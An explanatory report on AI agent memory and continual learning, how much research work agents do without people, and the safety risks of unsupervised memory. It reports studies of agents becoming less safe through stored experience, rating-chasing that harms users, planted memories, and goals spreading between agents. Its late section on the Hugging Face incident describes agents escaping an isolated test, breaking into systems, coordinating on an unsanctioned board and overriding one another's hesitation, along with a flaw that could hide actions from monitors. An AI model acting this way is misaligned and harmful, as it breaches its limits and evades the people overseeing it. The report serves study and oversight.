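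A company could measure directly how much correction an agent's own experience replaces. It would run three copies of the agent on a year of accounts. One copy would forget everything each month. Another would keep its records but get no corrections, and the last would keep its records and get the accountant's corrections too. An auditor would count the errors in the final three months without telling any of the copies what she found. The share of correction that experience replaced would be

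(errors of the forgetful copy − errors of the uncorrected copy) / (errors of the forgetful copy − errors of the corrected copy)

If the copies made 40, 31 and 22 errors, the share would be 9/18, or half.

The year should include a rule change, such as a new limit for equipment, to show whether an agent keeps applying outdated rules it learned in spring. It should also include cases that look unlike the earlier ones, as in *AhaBench* (2026), which changes the inputs to test whether an agent can still apply a relationship it found. The auditor should have each copy redo some of the January accounts in December, because learning something new can make an agent worse at what it could already do. Wang (2026) found in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that automatic improvements to an agent built on one another only when the process included checks against losing earlier skills.

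The result would probably differ by type of error. The uncorrected copy could learn from a double payment if the supplier returned the money, and from a bad estimate once the real bill arrived. But it could go on booking vans as repairs all year, because nothing would reveal the mistake. The company should calculate the share separately for each type of error. The accountant could then stop checking for mistakes the agent reliably discovers and spend her time on those only she would notice.

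## How much work current systems do without people

Even an agent that learns nothing from experience can do a lot of work alone if its model is good enough. Users care how often they have to step in, regardless of whether the agent's skill comes from its notes or its training. Researchers have measured how often people step in by giving agents long tasks and recording where they needed help. AI companies have also published figures on how their staff and customers use agents. These figures cover far more work than the researchers' tests, but outsiders can seldom check them.

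### One research project from start to finish

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on research questions from papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each had five days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for renting processors.

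One question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about the rows of a table from labelled examples in its context. A company might use such a model to predict which customers will pay late. If the company starts selling abroad, the predictions may get worse without anyone noticing, because the company only learns months later who paid late. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes in harmless ways, such as amounts being recorded in cents instead of euros.

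People did a good deal of work before the run began. The researchers who wrote the paper also wrote the question, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Kirgis and colleagues provided the accounts and wrote general rules for research. One rule required the agent to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second agent judged that it had explored enough.

The agent then read the literature and considered six approaches. Within 14 hours it had rejected all six based on small experiments and decided to write a paper arguing that the requested kind of alarm could not exist. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. It sent its first draft to AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". A repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn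 its conclusion, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

People intervened three times. They repaired a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing the session. They gave the agent an extra day when it stopped with three and a half hours left, because it had listed further experiments it would run with more time. They also asked it to rewrite the paper, which was very hard to follow. The agent submitted its final draft two hours before the new deadline, with 59 per cent of its model budget unspent.

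Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, gave the first agent's paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that none could work, which he called "a huge leap". It had also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, that alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real changes. The second agent's paper, about controlling a language model's personality traits, got 2 out of 6. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without reading them.

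### What the agents lacked

The agents did all of the engineering except for the bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own.

The agents did badly when those ideas failed. They made smaller and smaller claims, whereas a researcher might have designed a stronger experiment or started again with most of the time and money still available. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but they mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Automatic correction therefore won't replace an expert's correction unless the agent can also tell which criticisms should change its plan. It's also unclear how good the AI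 reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that agents had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others could check their interpretation. They also repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent failed in similar ways, except that it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

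Newer models may do better, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited what it would do on frontier AI research. The results also apply only to open-ended research. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent using an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app by itself.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on many separate tasks and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Because task length is measured in human working time, an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours.

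In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in its analysis, which cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth. A cut of a fifth would reduce Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon to 11 hours 36 minutes.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has few tasks that long, even though in January it raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Once a model passes most of those, few tasks are left to measure it with. METR warns that as models approach this limit, the estimates depend more and more on how the analyst fits the curve.

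METR may measure a new model's time horizon some time after its release, or not at all, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A missing figure is therefore not evidence about how capable a model is.

Time horizons measure work without people in the sense that nobody helps the agent during the test. But people have already written the task and decided how to score it, so the agent starts with human direction. Nobody needs to authorise anything either, because nothing in the real world depends on the result.

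### From half the time to almost always

A company would rarely accept an agent that fails half the time. To estimate how long a task the agent can do more reliably, one can assume that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

and the longest task with a success rate of at least *p* is

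*t* = *h* × log *p* / log 0.5

For a 16-hour horizon, this gives about 5 hours (16 × 0.322) at 80 per cent success and about 14 minutes (16 × 0.0145 hours) at 99 per cent.

These numbers assume that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, but the February estimates for Opus 4.6 don't fit that assumption. With constant risk, a 50 per cent horizon of 14.5 hours implies an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times the estimate of 1 hour 3 minutes. The agent therefore failed much more often on fairly short tasks than it would have if the risk were constant.

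One likely reason is that length is only part of what makes a task hard. An agent that misreads the request or lacks a skill it needs fails even a short task. It may also do some very long tasks well because they consist of many familiar steps.

Another curve fits both estimates. On this curve, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same proportion, about 31 per cent for Opus 4.6. The table compares the task lengths that the two curves imply.

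| Success rate | If the risk is constant | If the odds fall with each doubling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 14 h 30 min | 14 h 30 min |
| 80% | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 90% | 2 h 12 min | 14 min |
| 99% | 13 min | 9 sec |

The second curve matches the estimates at 50 and 80 per cent because it was calculated from them. Its figure of nine seconds is not believable as a measurement, since hardly any task is that short. The gap between 13 minutes and 9 seconds shows that a 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to near-perfect reliability. An operator who needs 99 per cent reliability has to test for it on the tasks the agent will do.

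Even 99 per cent accuracy may not be enough. At that rate, the accounting agent would make about 40 errors in its 4,000 monthly entries.

Low reliability matters less when software can check whether a result is correct. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts fail independently, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.5⁷). A programmer can run tests to find the attempt that worked. The accountant has no such test for whether a van is an asset, so she would have to compare the seven answers herself.

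### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. All the figures in the post are self-reported.

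In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour of an agent's time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's, and agents may be doing some work that nobody would have done before.

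In the six months before the post, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70 of every 100 such tasks, for example, they did fewer than 35 without help. The true intervention rate could be higher or lower, because OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would have failed alone, because the researcher may have changed her mind or wanted the result sooner.

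People seem to supply less information than before. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help when an experiment broke on the company's internal systems. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined. Attendance at several teams' office hours for such problems fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements. Staff report that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Agents can presumably find many of the answers in the company's code and documents, which would fit the optimistic view of external stores, but OpenAI doesn't report how they find them.

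Who directs the research has changed less. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work, high-level planning was still a minimal part. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

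### How much of its own development Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's attempt to measure, as a single number, how much of its AI research Claude does, and presents the company's own results. The method uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The scale rates how much of the work the AI does, whereas the tiers in the *Continual Learning Exam* rate how far an agent controls its own learning.

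Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

These figures are also self-reported, and Claude did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Using levels may also exaggerate the change since February, because if many kinds of task were just below AL4 then, a small improvement could have moved all of them up to it.

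At AL4, people supervise systems without watching every step. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software checked each action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software picked out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases. Software therefore already handles most routine authorisation at Anthropic.

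METR checked some of this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to extensive private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too.

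METR published a separate report the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR, a well-informed outsider, thus suspected that the models were further along than Anthropic had judged, and the public can't see most of its reasons.

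### When users approve and interrupt

Research laboratories employ some of the most experienced users of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wider group, including Claude Code users and companies that build their own agents on Claude. Its data are self-reported, and Claude did most of the sorting. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, so they describe older models.

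Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes that setting. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which is close to the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

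The agent often stopped on its own too. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons it stopped and the kind of human input each corresponds to.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Input it needed |
|---|---:|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Direction |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
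| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Direction |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | Authorisation |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Authorisation |

Almost half of the stops were about what the user wanted, and only about a fifth were about facts. A larger archive could also answer some of the questions about what the user wanted, if it recorded how the user had decided similar cases. None of the common reasons for stopping was a request for correction, probably because an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. Users made corrections by interrupting, and their most common reason for doing so, at 32 per cent, was to give Claude missing technical context or to correct it.

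The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them.

This may be right, but users may also have had good reasons to hold back. Someone responsible for the code might sensibly stop an agent after ten minutes, even if it would probably have succeeded alone. Anthropic's staff did need to help less over time. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

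Among agents that other companies had built on Claude, 73 per cent of tool calls (requests by the model to run software) appeared to involve a person in some way. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones, where approving every step takes too long. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. These averages combine uses that differ in important ways. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and finance and other business uses for a few per cent each. Some of the most independent agents traded cryptocurrency for profit, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

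### Assistants that are always on

Companies now also sell assistants that run without a person opening a session. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes OpenAI's dots, always-on assistants in ChatGPT, along with similar products from Meta and xAI. Since November 2026, users have been able to connect several computers to one dot and choose which of them it uses for each task. The dot can build and test an app on one machine while the user keeps writing code on another.

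An always-on assistant can work while the user is away, but it may still need the user's input. In OpenAI's example, the user still decides what to test and which computers the dot may use, and the dot sends back screenshots for her to look at. Meta's assistant can keep track of expenses and check a user's subscriptions. It would need permission to cancel a subscription, which the user could give each time or once in advance. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how often the assistants succeed or need help.

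### What people still supplied

The cases differ most in when people gave input. In the METR tests, people gave nearly all of it before the system started work, while Claude Code's users also gave it while the system worked.

| Case | Information | Direction | Correction | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon tests (METR) | Task description | Task and scoring | None during the test | None needed for real-world effects |
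| TabPFN project (Kirgis and colleagues) | Background to the question | Question, rules and standard | Request for a clearer paper | Accounts, budgets and extra day |
| Research tasks at OpenAI (OpenAI, self-reported) | Less help with internal systems than before | Priorities and choice of ideas | Interventions in many longer tasks | Scaling, pausing and release |
| Research that Claude leads (Anthropic, self-reported) | Not reported | High-level prompt | Human supervision | Mostly software, with a few cases sent to people |
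| Claude Code sessions (Anthropic, self-reported) | Test results and technical context | Choice of approach | Interruptions | Approvals and passwords |
| OpenAI's dots (ETV Bharat, company examples) | Not reported | Task and choice of computer | Results sent for the user to check | Access to computers |

Direction appears in every row of the table, partly because nobody asked these agents to choose their own goals. The table therefore can't show whether they would have chosen well.

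### Better memory or better models

None of these figures shows how much retrieval or memory contributed. METR's time horizons compare models that differ in their training. OpenAI's researchers got better models, more computing power and more practice with agents in the same months, and the agents' access to internal documents may have changed too. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent at Anthropic has the same problem. Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly, which suggests that new models were not the whole cause, but the growth could have come from users' increasing trust, their choice of harder tasks or changes to the harness.

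Limited evidence suggests that keeping more records would not have been enough in the research projects. The bug in OpenClaw wiped the TabPFN agent's context 14 times and the other agent's 5 times, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no difference in the quality of the agents' papers. The agents could still read their project files after each reset. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI test in which frontier models wrote down lessons from a complex board game. After 30 games with these notes, the models played no better than before.

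Other failures do look like memory problems. Both agents acknowledged their instructions early in the run and later ignored them, which Kirgis and colleagues blame partly on how the harness condensed their context as it filled up. Rereading a record of the rules before each decision might have kept the agent within the page limit, but it probably would not have helped the agent decide when to give up on a bad idea.

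## What happens when memory builds up without supervision

Rereading a record of the rules helps an agent only if the record is correct. After two years, the accounting agent might have 5,000 notes, most of which no person has read. The accountant has less to check each year if the notes preserve her corrections, but if they also preserve mistakes, she has to check the memory as well as the accounts.

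### How a wrong record spreads

Suppose nobody notices in October that the agent booked the purchase of the delivery van as a repair, and the agent stores the entry as a success. When the company buys a forklift in March, the search returns the van as the most similar case. The agent copies that entry, books the forklift as a repair and stores that as a success too. When a trailer arrives in June, the agent finds two past successes that agree, although it copied the second from the first.

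A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent bases each entry on the last similar one in its memory. It makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time if that record is right, and 80 per cent of the time if it is wrong. If *e*ₙ is the chance that entry *n* is wrong, then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = 0.8*e*ₙ + 0.05(1 − *e*ₙ)

If the record starts out correct, the error rate rises from 5 per cent for the first entry to 8.75 per cent for the second and eventually settles at 20 per cent. Copying has quadrupled the error rate, although the model is the same. If a reviewer kept nine in ten wrong entries out of the memory, the rate would settle at about 7 per cent.

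Repeated summarising can introduce errors even when every original record was right. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift. The company's owner might write that she would prefer to avoid new loans this year. One summary shortens this to "prefers to avoid loans" and the next to "no loans", which the agent then treats as a rule. The paper proposes measuring drift by comparing the memory with a reference record known to be true, but someone has to keep that record accurate.

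### What to store and what to delete

Experiments have found the same kind of copying in real agents. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on a computer network. Before each task, the agent retrieved up to four similar past tasks to use as examples.

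When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the old output was right, but it also leads the agent to repeat old errors.

The experiment compared four rules for what to store. The strictest kept only results that passed a comparison with the correct answer, a check that stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

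| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| What passed the comparison with correct answers | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was never better than storing nothing new. Storing only what a language model approved helped greatly with health records but made the driving agent perform worse than it did with only its starting examples.

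To test whether bad records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent after replacing its own paths in the retrieved examples with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When the uncorrected agent stored everything, or everything the language model approved, it fell further behind the corrected version over time. Under the strictest storage rule, it caught up after about 2,000 tasks.

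Deleting records brought a further gain. One method removed any record that the agent had used several times with poor results. When the strict comparison decided which results were poor, scores rose to 42.7 per cent on health records, 51.8 on driving and 67.7 on network attacks. Also removing rarely used records cut the health-record memory from 1,012 entries to 248, with a score of 42.9. But when the language model judged the results, removing records with poor results lowered the network agent's score from 60.7 to 53.1, since a poor judge can delete good records as well as store bad ones.

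These results favour a small memory with a strict check over a large memory without one. The accountant would have to provide that check for the accounting agent, but she might not need to review all 4,000 monthly entries if the agent kept only a few hundred as examples. Newer models may copy bad examples less readily than GPT-4o-mini, but Xiong and colleagues also saw experience-following in the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

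### When harmless experience makes an agent less safe

Memory can make an agent more dangerous even if every record describes harmless work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. They call such unintended changes misevolution.

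Agents can also learn to chase good ratings at someone else's expense. Shao and colleagues gave seven models short histories of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the ratings those actions had earned. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. In more than 60 per cent of the 40 cases, leading models chose the action with the best record over the interests of the user or the company. None did so without a history. The researchers wrote the histories to create this conflict, so the 60 per cent figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

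The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely for the first 50, so an inspection at that point would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its score on the safety test fell sharply.

Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 per cent to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

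One possible explanation is that a long prompt makes a model less careful, whatever it contains. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing tasks that agents carried out.

| Model | No experience | Harmless experience | Extra instructions of the same length |
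|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions made little difference, so most of the change must come from the content of the experience. Records of harmless work show an agent how to finish tasks but almost never when to refuse one. Retrieving more of these records at a time made GPT-4o less safe.

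Zhao and colleagues' results are close to a replication, with seven models, different tasks and different memory systems. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding records of refused requests reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse more harmless tasks. Someone therefore has to decide how much refusal is acceptable, which is a form of direction.

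### Separating memory from changing work

An agent in real use may make more mistakes over time simply because its work gets harder. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, written as the energy company approached collapse. Privacy violations and other unsafe replies accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory, because the emails became more numerous and sensitive.

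To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a stored record. In simulated work for a medical practice and a university, the memory systems that searched most widely eventually produced violations on 30 to 50 per cent of requests. A system that kept only recent messages stayed at about 10 to 20 per cent. These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Random requests showed the same upward trend, however.

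Some violations occurred when the agent combined records that were each correct. One email said that an employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay, and another promised a colleague £25,000. The agent summarised these as a range for European staff, then told a third employee that she would receive £20,000, which nobody had agreed to pay her.

Newer models were affected too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents with access to files and passwords, including some running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. As routine notes about unrelated work built up, all seven combinations of model and software exposed passwords more often, and no agent pointed out the problem. The increase was smallest for Opus 4.6.

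A true memory can also influence a decision it has nothing to do with. For example, if the owner once told the agent to find her the cheapest flights, it might later choose the lowest level of cover when it renews the warehouse insurance. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 105 such situations. Irrelevant preferences made the agents' choices worse in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories. The researchers had refined the situations to provoke the failure, so these rates also come from a stress test.

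### Planted memories

Attackers may put false records into an agent's memory. An attacker might hide a false claim about a supplier in a document that the agent summarises. If the agent stores the summary, it may retrieve the claim and act on it long after the attack.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that most existing defences examine one session at a time and so don't fully cover this delay. It also warns that a group of slightly biased records can change an agent's behaviour long before a filter flags any one of them. Keeping the source of each record, as Qiu recommends, would at least let a reviewer find everything that came from a suspect document.

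### Goals, influence and tests

The failures so far involve agents that misuse what they remember. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike consider a larger change, in which long experience alters an agent's goals. Their post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several ways this could happen.

Their first concern is that an agent's goals may shift during use. Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour, but after release the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and an accounting agent judged on how fast it closes the books might learn to ask the accountant fewer questions. An agent may also reconsider its goals when two of them conflict. If it has a lasting memory, its conclusions can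 then affect all its later work.

The second concern is that goals could spread between agents through shared memory. If a hundred copies of the accounting agent use one set of notes, a bad rule written by one copy can reach the other ninety-nine. Subramani and Arike cite Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a reason to write notes that change how other copies behave. They think this would be most dangerous if the shared memory were in a form people couldn't read.

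Tests before release could also become less informative. A developer can put a new model through thousands of invented scenarios, but the model doesn't yet have the memories it will have after six months of work. A tester could make up as many memories, but it's hard to invent months of events that led to one another, as the unreasonable refund led to the high rating and then to the bad rule. Repeating the tests periodically during use would help, but would take considerable resources.

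Existing experiments support this last concern most directly, since the coding agent that refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests would have looked safe in a test without memory. The evidence for the other two is weaker. Shao and colleagues showed that agents can learn bad rules from ratings, but learning a bad rule about refunds is very different from forming a new long-term goal.

If a system learned by changing its weights, all three problems would be harder to detect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a model that can forget old skills could also forget its safety training, since the same weights hold both.

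### What readable memories offer

Subramani and Arike also describe how memory could make agents safer. If an agent keeps its notes in ordinary language, a monitor can read what it has learned as well as what it is doing. Developers might also correct a failure soon after it appears during deployment, and an honest agent that remembers its earlier actions could explain them better. A reader of their post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values more reliably than what it says.

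Some evidence suggests that monitoring of this kind can work. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the records an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. In their two simulated workplaces, it caught 97 and 98 per cent of the violations that memory caused. Judging by its other scores, about half of its warnings were false alarms, so a company would need a person or a second system to check them, or accept that the agent would often work without its memory.

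Monitoring is harder when no single record causes the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each record was harmless on its own, so someone reading them one by one would have had no reason to delete any. The company would also have to test the agent's behavior with all its records in place. A readable memory makes oversight easier, but the amount to oversee grows as the agent works unsupervised for longer.

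### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately had shared information on an unsanctioned message board.

The case shows that shared records can spread goals as well as facts. Agents built on one another's discoveries, and some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. One hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others read the same board and refused to take part, so reading it did not determine what an agent would do.

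The episode is much weaker evidence about long-term memory. The board lasted weeks, not years, and the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some cheating, which may have contributed. In early July the company cleared the board without understanding its importance, and agents soon started another. This suggests that the agents shared information more because of their training and the difficulty of their tasks than because of their accumulated notes.

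### Pauses and monitoring

In August, OpenAI announced that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It used the time to strengthen its security and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Serious warnings go to researchers and security staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the warning is false. The new security controls increase the computation needed for parts of training by about 20 per cent on average, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

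OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But one internal team had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the leaders who handled the July security response didn't know how significant this was. Clearer rules about who must act on a warning may therefore matter as much as better detection. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases by itself, so people would set the rules for stopping an agent but not make each decision.

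A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During training, the company now gives these models stored web pages instead of live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

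Outsiders can't yet confirm that the new safeguards are sufficient. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
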